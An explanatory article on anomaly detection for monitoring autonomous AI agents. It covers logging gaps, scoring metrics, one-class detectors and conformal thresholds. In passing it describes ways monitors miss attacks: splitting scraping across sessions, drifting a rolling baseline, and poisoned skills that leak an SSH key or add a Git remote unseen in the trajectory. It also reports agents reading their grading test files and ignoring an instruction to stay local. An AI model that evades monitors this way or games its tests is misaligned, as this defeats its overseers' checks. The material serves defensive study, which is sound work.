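# Anomaly detection for monitoring autonomous AI systems, and what a reported detection accuracy means

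## What a monitor sees, what counts as an anomaly, and how detection is scored

Anomaly detection is the task of finding patterns in data that do not fit expected behaviour (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009, *Anomaly detection*). Banks apply it to card payments, and factories apply it to machine readings. Engineers now also apply it to autonomous systems, which choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. These systems include vehicles, drones, robots, and software agents in which a large language model decides which tools to call. The detector reads the system's records and raises an alert when the system's behaviour departs from what is expected. Researchers and vendors usually sum up the detector's quality in one or two numbers, but what these numbers mean depends on choices that cannot be inferred from the numbers alone.

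Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a monitoring service for business agents that was in private preview in September 2026. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an inventory agent with a tool called `list_inventory`. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, each time with a new offset (the place in the list from which to start), until it has copied out the entire catalogue. No call returns an error or breaks an explicit policy, but the service flags the session because of the number and repetition of the calls, and a language model then examines it more closely. The example doesn't establish whether anybody did wrong, since the user could be a stock auditor or a competitor.

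### What the record holds and what it leaves out

A monitor can only judge what somebody recorded. For a software agent the record is a trajectory, also called a trace: the task, each action and what came back. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding faulty steps in agent runs, writes it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction, r the reasoning text that the model generates at a step, a the action it takes (usually a tool call) and o the observation that the environment returns. In the inventory case I is the user's request, each a is a call to `list_inventory` with a new offset, and each o is a page of 100 items. Where several agents work together, the messages between them belong in the record as well. Vehicles and robots produce something less tidy, namely streams of sensor readings alongside the commands that go to motors and brakes.

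Real logs often contain less than the formula does. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, has a specification for agents that is still in development, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It requires only the operation name and the model provider for every agent call. The agent's name and the conversation identifier are included when they are available, and an error type is included when the call fails. The system instructions and chat messages are opt-in. A team that accepts the defaults could therefore be able to count the inventory agent's calls but not read what the user asked for. Google's service avoids this by requiring users to capture prompts and responses, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*.

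Cost is another reason for gaps. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive to be practical, and that the data are held by several companies that do not share them. They recommend that companies log selectively and watch high-stakes agents more closely, and they point to network engineers, who may log one packet in every thousand. This is sensible on cost, but sampling at that rate would fail in a case like the inventory agent's, where a catalogue of 20,000 items takes 200 calls and the sample would most likely contain none of them.

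Even a full trajectory leaves out much of what an agent does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that logs an agent's system calls from outside the agent. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. In one run, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. One step of the trajectory was a short piece of code, but the system log for that step showed 35 connections to Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, to look up seven titles.

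They also constructed a malicious version of the task, in which an added instruction steered the agent to run a script named `sync_cache.sh`. The trajectory recorded one tool call that finished successfully, but the script had opened the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and connected to an outside server to upload it. A detector that reads only the trajectory would see just the innocuous tool call. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning text they return, so a detector can read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. And because the agent writes the trajectory itself, the trajectory is good evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates.

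System logs don't show the purpose of an agent's actions. When Bühler and colleagues could not tell from their own reports what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the trajectory.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

The literature commonly sorts anomalies into three types. A point anomaly is a single observation that stands out from the rest of the data. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of an unusually large credit transaction. If an agent whose job is to summarise meeting notes opened a private key file, that would be a point anomaly, because that step alone is enough to raise concern.

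A contextual anomaly is normal in one setting and abnormal in another. For example, a temperature of 35 °C is normal in Germany in July but abnormal in January. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) notes that an anomalous entry can have exactly the same features as a normal one and differ only in its surroundings. Bühler and colleagues describe a real case from the disclosures that OpenAI began to make in September 2026. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together and had been told to use only local files. A fault in the setup prevented them from opening each other's saved files, so they resorted to exchanging the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. Uploading a file is routine for many agents, but the instruction made it anomalous here, so a monitor could not identify the anomaly from a log that omitted the instruction.

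*Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) defines a collective anomaly as a group of observations that is abnormal as a whole even if each one is normal in isolation. An example is a bank customer who usually withdraws $500 only now and then but does so every day for a week. The inventory agent's case is also a collective anomaly, because the tool is meant to return pages of items and only the long run of them is odd.

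The type matters because some methods that find point anomalies miss the other two types. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which presents a small detector for agent runs, gives an example. The first version turned each step of a run into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), averaged the vectors and looked for runs whose average was an outlier. Its F1 score was below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, because averaging diluted a bad step among the good ones. The second version looked for contextual anomalies, which it defined as mismatches between a run and its task, and F1 rose to about 0.82. It still ignored the order of the steps and performed poorly when the format of the runs changed.

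Knowing the type of anomaly is not enough to choose a method either. *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to select detectors for time series, observes that the most accurate model varies between series even when the anomalies are of the same type.

"Expected" behavior also has to be defined for each agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests tracking outbound email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commit rates and commands for a coding agent, and query volume for a data analysis agent. Two hundred database queries in an hour might be normal for the data analysis agent but a serious warning sign for the support agent.

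### Anomaly, failure and hazard

People who buy a monitor mostly want to prevent harm, but an anomaly detector looks for *anomalies*, which are behaviours that depart from an expected pattern. A *failure* is a run that does not do what it was supposed to do, and a *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, whether or not the harm has happened yet. A run can involve any one of these without the others.

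The experiments of Bühler and colleagues supply an example for each combination of unusual and harmful:

| | Harmless | Harmful or hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary-looking** | The agent reads the bibliography, checks the entries with Crossref and writes its answer. | A script adds an attacker's address to the project's Git settings, inside the folder where the agent may write. |
| **Unusual** | The agent also searches Bing and DuckDuckGo, which it did not do in two other runs, and still passes all nine tests. | A script reads the private SSH key and connects to an unlisted server. |

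One of the three runs was unusual but harmless. The researchers measured how much the commands in different runs overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same commands in the same proportions. The other two runs scored 0.67 against each other, while this one scored only 0.36 against either. An anomaly detector would be right to flag it, but an operator who blocked it would have blocked a correct answer. The run was still flawed, because the agent based its verdict on suspicious-looking identifiers after its searches had failed, and the researchers classed the extra searches as network access that nobody had requested.

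The Git case is more worrying. Git is the standard system for tracking versions of code, and programmers often add remote addresses to it. The malicious address is a hazard during the run but does no damage until the agent later sends code there, so the task itself may still succeed. None of the tool's general security rules matched.

Tests of the final result do not fill the gap. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of a task and a model in which all three runs had passed every test. In 16 of them the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one run, and in 6 it had read the test files used to grade it. All 6 were among the 27 combinations that used DeepSeek-v4-flash. A detector that learned "normal" from that model's successful runs might well treat reading the test files as normal, because harmful behaviour is not anomalous if it is common enough.

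The same researchers separate obligations, which a run should meet, from prohibitions, which it must never break. A monitor can confirm a missed obligation only once the run is over, but it can confirm a broken prohibition from a single system call. Checking one does not cover the other, because an agent can ignore its developers' guidance without doing anything forbidden, or follow poisoned guidance exactly and leak a key.

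The inventory agent was clearly anomalous, but it did not fail. Whether it was a hazard depends on who the user was and what the catalogue was worth, and neither fact is in the sequence of calls. An alert of this kind is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that something is wrong.

### The unit of judgment

Before scoring a detector, evaluators have to decide whether each answer covers a single step, a session (one run or conversation) or a whole workflow that spans several sessions and agents. Published detectors differ. *Trajectory Guard* gives one judgment per trajectory. *TrajAD* trains a model to judge the whole run and identify the faulty step. Google Cloud gives each session a confidence score between 0 and 1 that it contains a true anomaly, along with references to individual invocations inside it. The security rules in *AgentSpy* each examine one system call, but its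 published results count runs.

These differences can affect reported scores more than any difference in how well the detectors work. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal steps and its errors are independent, the chance that a normal 50-step session receives at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. One maker could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 1% per step and another a rate of 40% per session, for the same software on the same data.

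Scoring by session instead of by step can raise recall, the share of true anomalies that the detector flags. If the detector flags a normal step in an anomalous session but misses the anomalous step, the result is a success when scored by session, but one miss and one false alarm when scored by step. Per-step and per-session figures therefore cannot be compared unless someone rescores the raw outputs of both detectors in the same way.

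The choice also limits what a detector can find. If the 200 catalogue calls are split over forty sessions of five calls each, no session looks strange. Only a monitor that judges the workflow, or everything one user does in a week, could catch the pattern.

### From a confusion matrix to the usual measures

A confusion matrix is a table that compares a detector's results with what was true. *AgentSpy*'s security test provides a small, real example. It used five types of attack, each hidden in a skill, which is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. The researchers ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction.

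| | Detector alerts | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent carried out the attack** | 14 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 18 |
| **Agent did not** | 0 (false positives) | 32 (true negatives) | 32 |

Bühler and colleagues report the precision and the recall. The other values follow from the same counts.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
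| Accuracy | Share of all runs that the detector judges correctly | (14 + 32) / 50 | 0.92 |
| Recall | Share of true anomalies that it flags | 14 / 18 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate | Share of normal runs that it flags | 0 / 32 | 0.00 |
| Precision | Share of alerts that are true anomalies | 14 / 14 | 1.00 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 0 + 4) | 0.88 |

The detector missed all 4 Git attacks and caught all 14 attacks of other types. Its recall of 0.78 therefore mostly reflects how many attacks of each type the test contained. If half of the attacks had been Git attacks, recall would have been 0.50.

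Recall also depends on how runs are labeled. In seven runs, the agent met the malicious instruction but did not carry out the attack. The researchers labeled these runs normal, which is reasonable for a tool that monitors actions. Someone who wanted to detect every poisoned skill would count them as misses, and recall would drop to 14 out of 25, or 0.56.

The perfect score on false alarms is based on 32 runs. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 9% would raise no false alarms in 32 independent normal runs about one time in twenty.

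Accuracy is the measure that most often misleads, because it counts every normal run a detector leaves unflagged as a correct answer. If 10 of 10,000 live runs are anomalous, a detector that never raises an alert is 99.9% accurate but has zero recall. A detector that catches all ten anomalies but raises 100 false alarms is only 99.0% accurate, so choosing by accuracy would favor the one that never alerts. On the 50 runs of the *AgentSpy* test, 36% of which contained an attack, a detector that never alerts would have been only 64% accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the accuracy of never alerting on the same data.

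F1 avoids this problem because it leaves out true negatives, so a detector that flags nothing scores zero. But the same F1 can describe very different detectors. An F1 of 0.82 could come from precision and recall of 0.82 each, or from a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.99, in which case the detector would miss fewer anomalies but raise more false alarms. A detector that flags everything can also earn a fair score, with an F1 of 0.67 when half of the test runs are anomalous. F1 also falls as anomalies become rarer, even if the detector has not changed, because precision falls.

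These measures all describe a detector at one setting. Many detectors output an anomaly score, like Google's confidence score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but usually raises the false positive rate too. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

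Suppose two anomalous runs score 0.9 and 0.5, and four normal runs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each anomalous run with each normal run gives eight pairs. The anomalous run scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector catches one of the two anomalies with no false alarms. At 0.4, it catches both but also flags one of the four normal runs. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, so the operator can't use it to choose between them.

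A set of rules that outputs only yes or no, such as the one in *AgentSpy*, has no threshold to adjust. Its confusion matrix gives a single point on the plot, with a false positive rate of 0 and a recall of 0.78. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines encloses an area of 0.89, which is higher than the recall but adds no information.

*AgentSpy* also reports a figure that resembles an AUC and could easily be mistaken for a detection rate. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more alike than a set of three that included runs of a different task. This figure measures how well the tool tells tasks apart, with each set of three runs as the unit. It is decent evidence that the tool's summaries capture what an agent did, but it doesn't show how many attacks the tool would catch. The relevant figure for that is the 14 out of 18.

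## Detectors that learn normal behaviour

The rules in *AgentSpy* missed all four Git attacks because no rule covered them. A builder who can't list every kind of bad behaviour can instead describe good behaviour and raise an alert when a run doesn't fit. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives the standard definition of this approach, called one-class anomaly detection, in which the detector learns from safe examples only and scores each new input by how typical it is of them. Normal runs are easy to collect, but labelled failures are scarce and cover only failures that someone has already seen.

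### Baselines built from counts

The simplest detector takes a number that the system already logs, such as tool calls per session, and compares each new session with recent ones. The usual score is the z-score, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the inventory agent's last ten sessions took 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 6, 5, 7, 3 and 5 calls. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.15. A session of 8 calls is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the session that copied the catalogue in 200 calls is 169 above it. A rolling baseline drops the oldest session whenever a new one finishes, so it adjusts to gradual changes in use. A patient attacker can exploit this by adding a call every few days, which raises the mean slowly enough that each session stays close to it.

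*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) uses z-scores at two scales, comparing each document with the others in the same run and each run with all other runs. The threshold is 2 for most measures, which normally distributed values exceed about 2.3% of the time. It is 3 for timings, because a few slow steps are routine.

When they compare runs, they leave the run under test out of the mean and standard deviation, which matters a lot in small samples. If the 200-call session is included in its own baseline, the standard deviation jumps to 59 and the score drops from 169 to 3.0. No member of a group of n can score above (n − 1)/√n against a baseline that includes it. Their comparison of documents, however, includes the document under test, and each run had ten documents, so the highest possible score was 2.85. A threshold of 3 could therefore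 never trigger an alert, and the one monitor that used only that threshold contributed none of the study's 10,453 findings.

Simple counts, such as the number of steps in a run, can still be hard to beat. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested several detectors on 660 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. The number of steps alone separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.716, and transcript length alone did so with an AUC of 0.640. But the AUC for transcript length was 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and only 0.456 on the retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. Such baselines need to be fitted to each type of task, and a more complicated detector is worth using only if it outperforms them.

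### Averaged embeddings and the step they hide

Counts don't capture what the steps were about. To include that, engineers use an embedding model to turn the text of each step into a vector. Most standard detectors expect one fixed-length vector per run, but runs differ in their number of steps, so the common shortcut is to average the step vectors.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the collection of runs by picking a random feature and a random cut point. A run far from the rest ends up alone after few cuts, and fewer cuts mean a higher anomaly score. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) instead draws a boundary around most of the normal runs and treats any run outside it as anomalous.

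*Trajectory Guard* tried the isolation forest and the SVM on averaged embeddings and obtained F1 scores of 0.53 and 0.55. Both are below the 0.63 that a detector would have scored by flagging every run, since about 46% of the test runs were anomalous. Precision was 0.43 and 0.45, so a flagged run was no more likely to be anomalous than one picked at random.

Averaging over a run can hide a single bad step. Suppose that normal steps vary independently along some direction with standard deviation σ, and that one bad step lies 6σ from their mean. In a run of n steps, the bad step moves the average by 6σ/n. The averages of normal runs have a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the bad step shifts the run's average by only 6/√n standard deviations. That is 1.9 for a run of 10 steps and 0.85 for a run of 50. The bad step is even harder to detect in real runs, because normal runs on different tasks already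 have different averages.

One remedy is to score every step and keep the worst score. Naagarajan and Streif do this with the agent's activations, the internal numbers that its language model computes, which they record just before each action. They first average the activations from trusted runs, which an operator can tell were successful from the outcome, such as a correct booking in the database. A step's score is its distance from that average, and the run's score is its largest step score. This method had an AUC of 0.787, against 0.551 for a detector that compared the text of the whole run with trusted text.

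This comparison changes both the signal and the way of combining steps, so it can't show that taking the worst step caused the improvement. Naagarajan and Streif found that the maximum was not the best rule on most of their datasets. One likely reason is that a long normal run has many chances to contain one odd step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead models how the activations change from step to step in successful runs, then marks the steps of a failed run that deviate from this pattern.

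Activations are available only to someone who runs the model or has access to its internals. Text is easier to get, but the accuracy of a text detector can depend on the other party in the conversation. When Naagarajan and Streif kept the same agent but swapped the language model that played the customer, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation detector's rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

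### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. If the training data contains only normal runs, the network should rebuild normal runs well and abnormal ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt copy.

A simple linear autoencoder for the inventory agent might read two numbers, the calls made and the pages returned, but store only one. In normal sessions every call returns a page, so the network learns to store one number and output it twice. It reproduces a session with 6 calls and 6 pages exactly. For a session with 6 calls and no pages, it outputs 3 and 3, an error of (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. But it also reproduces the session with 200 calls and 200 pages exactly, because the two numbers are still equal, even though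 a simple count of calls would flag that session immediately.

*Trajectory Guard* tried three detectors on averaged embeddings. The best was a variational autoencoder, which also learns a probability distribution for the compressed numbers. Its precision was 0.86, but its recall was 0.57, so it missed about 43% of the anomalies.

### Checking a plan against its task

The final version of Laksh Advani's *Trajectory Guard* keeps a run's steps in order and trains one model to judge both whether the run suits its task and whether the steps form a sensible sequence.

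An embedding model first turns the task and each step into vectors of 384 numbers. A small network, the task encoder, compresses the task's vector to 128 numbers. The trajectory encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. After the last step, the 128 numbers in its memory represent the whole run. A second GRU, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original steps from those numbers.

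The triplet loss trains the two encoders to place a task close to its own run and far from the runs of other tasks. For one such comparison the standard form is

L_triplet = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1)

where d is a distance and 1 is the margin that Advani chose. If a task lies 0.4 from its own run and 1.1 from another task's run, the loss is 0.3, and training will push the two runs further apart. Once the other run is at least 1.4 away, the loss is zero. Training uses batches of 16 pairs of task and run, so each task has 15 wrong runs for comparison. All of them are good runs for some other task, which is how the model can learn about mismatches without any faulty examples.

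The reconstruction loss is the mean squared error between the original steps and the decoder's copy. It rewards the encoder for retaining which steps occurred and in what order. The training objective adds the two losses, with half weight on the second:

L = L_triplet + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

Advani then ran an ablation, removing each loss in turn. The detector reached an F1 of 0.82 with the triplet loss alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction loss alone, and 0.92 with both. The earlier version of the detector, which ignored the order of the steps, also reached 0.82. Reading the steps in order may therefore help little unless the decoder forces the network to retain that order.

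The ablation is decent evidence that the two losses catch different faults, but the figures are probably somewhat too high, because Advani ran it on the same validation set used to choose the alert threshold. That set contained anomalies written by GPT-5, and the threshold was the one that maximised F1 on it. The detector learned from 5,752 good runs, but it is not purely one-class, since setting its threshold required examples of faults.

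The design has two weaknesses. First, the wrong run in training is an entire plan for a different task, while the faults to be found are much subtler: one to three bad steps in an otherwise suitable plan. Second, the fixed-size memory represents a run of any length with 128 numbers, which brings back some of the problems with averaging. Advani found that long valid runs reconstruct poorly, so precision drops beyond ten steps.

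### Near misses and many kinds of normal

A natural remedy for the first of these weaknesses is to train on near misses, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make in *SKYNET* by altering good runs. Their detector, Skynet, judges whole workflows that may involve several agents. It first turns the logs into a directed graph. Each node is a step, labelled with the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and the status. Each edge records a relationship between steps, such as order in time, delegation, a message or a flow of data.

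Zhang and colleagues identify four invariants, which are properties that normal workflows keep. For each invariant, they make copies of a normal graph with the smallest change they can find that breaks only that invariant.

| Invariant | What holds in a normal workflow | How the altered copy breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Agents act and delegate within their function | An action moves to an agent that should not perform it |
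| Provenance and trust | Data come from expected sources, and untrusted data do not steer high-stakes actions | One step takes its input from an unusual source |
| Dependency and coordination | Prerequisites are in place and hand-offs close properly | One hand-off disappears or an extra one appears |
| Stability | Retries and loops stay within bounds | A retry or loop runs on too long |

They also make harmless copies that keep all four properties, for example by paraphrasing notes, reordering independent operations or cutting a run short. Two encoders then turn every graph into vectors. The semantic encoder uses the attributes of the steps and edges, and the structural encoder uses the shape of the graph, such as how many connections a step has and how far it is from the start and end. Both are used because an attack may combine ordinary actions in an odd arrangement, while a failure may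 have wrong content in an ordinary one.

Both encoders learn from a contrastive loss:

ℓ = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a run and its harmless copy, each s⁻ is its similarity to an altered copy or to a different run, and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, s⁺ = 0.9 and a single comparison at s⁻ = 0.8, the loss is 0.60. Replacing that comparison with a very different run at s⁻ = 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.18. The detector therefore learns mostly from comparisons with altered copies or other runs that closely resemble the original. The total loss weights the semantic part by 0.6 and the structural part by 0.4.

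After training, Skynet joins the two vectors and sorts the 4,494 normal training runs into 150 clusters, about 30 runs per cluster on average. The anomaly score of a new run is its squared distance to the nearest cluster centre:

S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

Suppose there are only two kinds of normal run, centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A normal run at (9, 1) scores 2, and a strange run at (5, 0), which resembles neither kind, scores 25. A detector with a single centre would place it at the average, (5, 0). The normal run would then score 17 and the strange one 0.

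The ablation bears this out. It tested all 808 anomalies from the study's three benchmarks together.

| Version of Skynet | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 94.8% | 0.71% |
| Without workflow-aware copies | 93.5% | 0.98% |
| Without the copies that break an invariant | 90.7% | 1.07% |
| Without the structural encoder | 90.6% | 0.89% |
| One cluster instead of 150 | 65.6% | 0.71% |

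The loss of 29 points with a single cluster is too large to be due to chance. The other differences are much less certain. In the main experiment, on the same data, the full detector had a recall of 89.4%, so results for the same design differed by 5.4 points, more than the effect of any other component in the table. The false positive rates are based on 562 normal runs, so 0.71% is four false alarms and 1.07% is six. Without the invariant-breaking copies, recall fell only from 94.8% to 90.7%, though Zhang and colleagues at one point call this a collapse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) adds that the normal and anomalous runs came from different sources, which could inflate recall in every row.

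### How far normal runs alone can go

Neither Advani nor Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with one that had learned from labelled failures. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 25 other methods. Teams of agents solved escape-room puzzles whose correct actions were all known in advance, which produced 17,180 labelled actions, about 20% of them wrong. The best one-class method, which models the agents as a graph, reached an AUC of 0.70. Another graph method scored 0.42, worse than random guessing. The best method with full access to labels reached 0.88.

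A wrong calculation looks a lot like a right one, which probably explains much of the gap. Ma and colleagues found that one-class methods often had more trouble with errors that ruined a puzzle than with other errors.

Labelled failures do not always improve detection much. Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals with equal weights and got an AUC of 0.859, and tuning the weights on labelled failures raised it only to 0.862. Most failures in their data were runs in which the agent gave up early, and giving up seems to change the agent's internal state more than a confident wrong answer does. In their tests on arithmetic problems, where failure meant a wrong answer, the AUC was generally lower. Whether normal runs are enough to build a detector may therefore depend on which failures matter most.

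### Setting the threshold

An operator can also use normal runs to set a one-class detector's alert threshold. To flag about 10% of normal runs, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 90% of them stay below. Naagarajan and Streif do this with their trusted runs. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) applies the same method to an isolation forest used to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

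A conformal p-value is a more careful version of the same idea. The operator sets aside n normal runs for calibration, scores them, and compares each new run with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few normal runs look as strange as the run being tested. Suppose nine calibration runs score 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.5. A new run with a score of 2.5 has two calibration scores above it, so p = (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. A new run with a score of 4.0 has none, so p = (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. If the operator raises an alert whenever p is at most 0.1, only the second run triggers one.

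The guarantee is that a normal run will have a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, whatever the detector. It requires the new normal run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The example has nine calibration runs and one new run. If they are exchangeable, the new run has a one in ten chance of scoring highest, and only then is p equal to 0.1. The plain 90th percentile of the nine calibration scores, with the usual interpolation, is 2.86. A new normal run would exceed that with a probability between 10% and 20%, so the added 1s in the formula matter when n is small.

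A score of 40 would also give p = 0.1. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that the p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration runs. A false positive rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 calibration runs, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. Naagarajan and Streif report that their calibration remained stable with as few as five trusted runs. Five runs may be enough to rank new runs by strangeness, but the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, which is too large to guarantee a false positive rate of 10%.

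Calibration runs must also be separate from training runs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the detector learns its score from one dataset and is calibrated on another. If it is calibrated on its training runs, the calibration scores come out too low because the detector has already adapted to them. An extreme case is a detector that stores every training run and scores a new run by its distance to the nearest stored one. Each training run is at distance zero from itself, so calibrating on those runs would set the threshold to zero, and nearly every new run would trigger an alert.

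Skynet sets its threshold using the same training runs that determined its cluster centres, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply. In the test it still met its target of flagging fewer than 1% of normal runs, with 5 of the 562 held-out runs flagged (0.89%), but a more flexible model or a smaller training set could miss the target badly. Naagarajan and Streif, who had few successful runs to set aside, instead score each trusted run against a reference built without it.

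Even with clean data, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration runs and a target false positive rate of 1%, the true rate exceeds 2% for about one calibration set in seven. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that p-values from the same calibration set depend on one another, so an unlucky set affects every later run. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* offers a stricter version whose guarantee holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. Collecting more calibration runs also helps.

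Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A new model version, a new tool or a change in customers makes today's normal runs differ from last month's, and the guaranteed false positive rate no longer holds. Naagarajan and Streif found that their reference did not transfer cleanly between domains or remain valid when the agent changed, and they recommend calibrating separately for each deployment and rechecking periodically. The guarantee also does not cover recall. A detector that scores runs at random would satisfy it, but at a false positive rate of 5% would catch only about 5% of anomalies.

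### When the normal runs are faulty

The methods described so far need a supply of normal runs that are also successful, which many agents can't provide. Only 64 of the 660 τ-bench runs succeeded, and of the model families that Naagarajan and Streif tried, only Llama-3.1 succeeded often enough on that benchmark to build a reference. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested solved between 17% and 48% of their escape rooms, depending on the model. A detector trained on all of these agents' runs would learn mostly from failures.

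Some contamination is tolerable. The activation detector remained useful when about 30% of its calibration set consisted of unlabelled failures. However, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows why outliers in the calibration data make conformal p-values too cautious, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. If a failed run with a score of 6 is mistakenly added to the nine calibration runs above, a new run with a score of 4.0 gets p = 2/11, or 0.18, and no longer triggers an alert at 0.1.

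Boston and colleagues studied a harder case, in which every run had the same faults. Their agent was an early-stage system for an audit task, finding bills missing from a company's accounts. They generated 120 bundles of ten documents each, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for fictional manufacturers. Twenty bundles were clean. The other 100 each contained exactly one injected error and had a clean twin. The errors were of five types, at four levels of difficulty. They ran the agent on all the bundles, including the twins, for a total of 220 runs.

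The agent had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare each document with others received no others. Eight monitors, all based on rules or z-scores, checked the agent's logs. Across the 100 pairs, the monitors did not distinguish the runs with an injected error from the matching clean runs.

The output of one monitor, which checked whether the extracted data had a basis in the document, shows why. It produced 45.7 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.0, because nearly every document that wasn't an invoice failed the check whether or not it contained an error. A detector that learned from these runs would accept about 46 failed extractions as normal. Boston and colleagues call this masking, and they expect it to be complete only when a defect affects every input in the same way. A defect that cuts off only long documents, for example,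 should leave errors in short documents detectable.

The experiment involved one agent and one audit procedure, and the paper gives no significance test for the comparison. The agent was also an extreme case, since it reported no problem in any document. Independent checkers had confirmed each error beforehand, so a monitor that itself compared the invoices with the purchase orders could have found some of them. The agent's logs contained no trace of the errors, so a more sophisticated detector reading the same logs would probably have done no better.

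Boston and colleagues propose that monitoring change as a system matures, first identifying structural defects for engineers to repair, then looking for errors in individual tasks, and finally tracking reliability over time. They also sort findings by severity so that people see only the serious ones, which reduced 10,453 findings to 243. However, 220 of those came from a monitor that fired once in every run because the test simulator had counted hidden system files as documents. The monitor correctly detected that the numbers didn't match, but the simulator was at fault, so only the other 23 findings concerned the agent.

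Their evidence covers only the first stage. They predict that repairing the extraction step will reduce its findings from 45.7 per run to nearly zero and reveal errors in individual tasks, but they did not repair the agent and repeat the test.

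## Detectors built from rules, labelled faults or a language model's judgment

A detector that learns from an agent's own runs is of little use when nearly all of those runs are faulty. The builder then has to supply an outside standard by writing rules, collecting labelled faults or asking a language model to judge each run.

### Rules for single actions and for sequences

The simplest rule checks one action at a time. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration agent that handles returns for a shop. A customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. A gateway between the agent and the database compares the refund with a fixed limit and blocks it, even if the customer has persuaded the model to approve it. Putting the same limit in the agent's instructions would protect the shop less, because a cleverly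 worded message can override instructions but can't change the gateway's code. The gateway would still let through a $149 refund for goods that the customer never sent back.

Many policies concern the order of actions that are each acceptable alone. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that enforces such policies while an agent runs. Adapters translate the logs of different agent products into one stream of events. Each event has a type, such as `goal.set`, `tool.invoke` or `agent.msg.send`, and includes the agent's identity and risk tier. The framework turns each rule into a finite-state machine, which is in one of a few states and changes state only when an event of the right kind arrives. Each agent has its own machines, and the work per event is proportional to the number of rules active for that agent.

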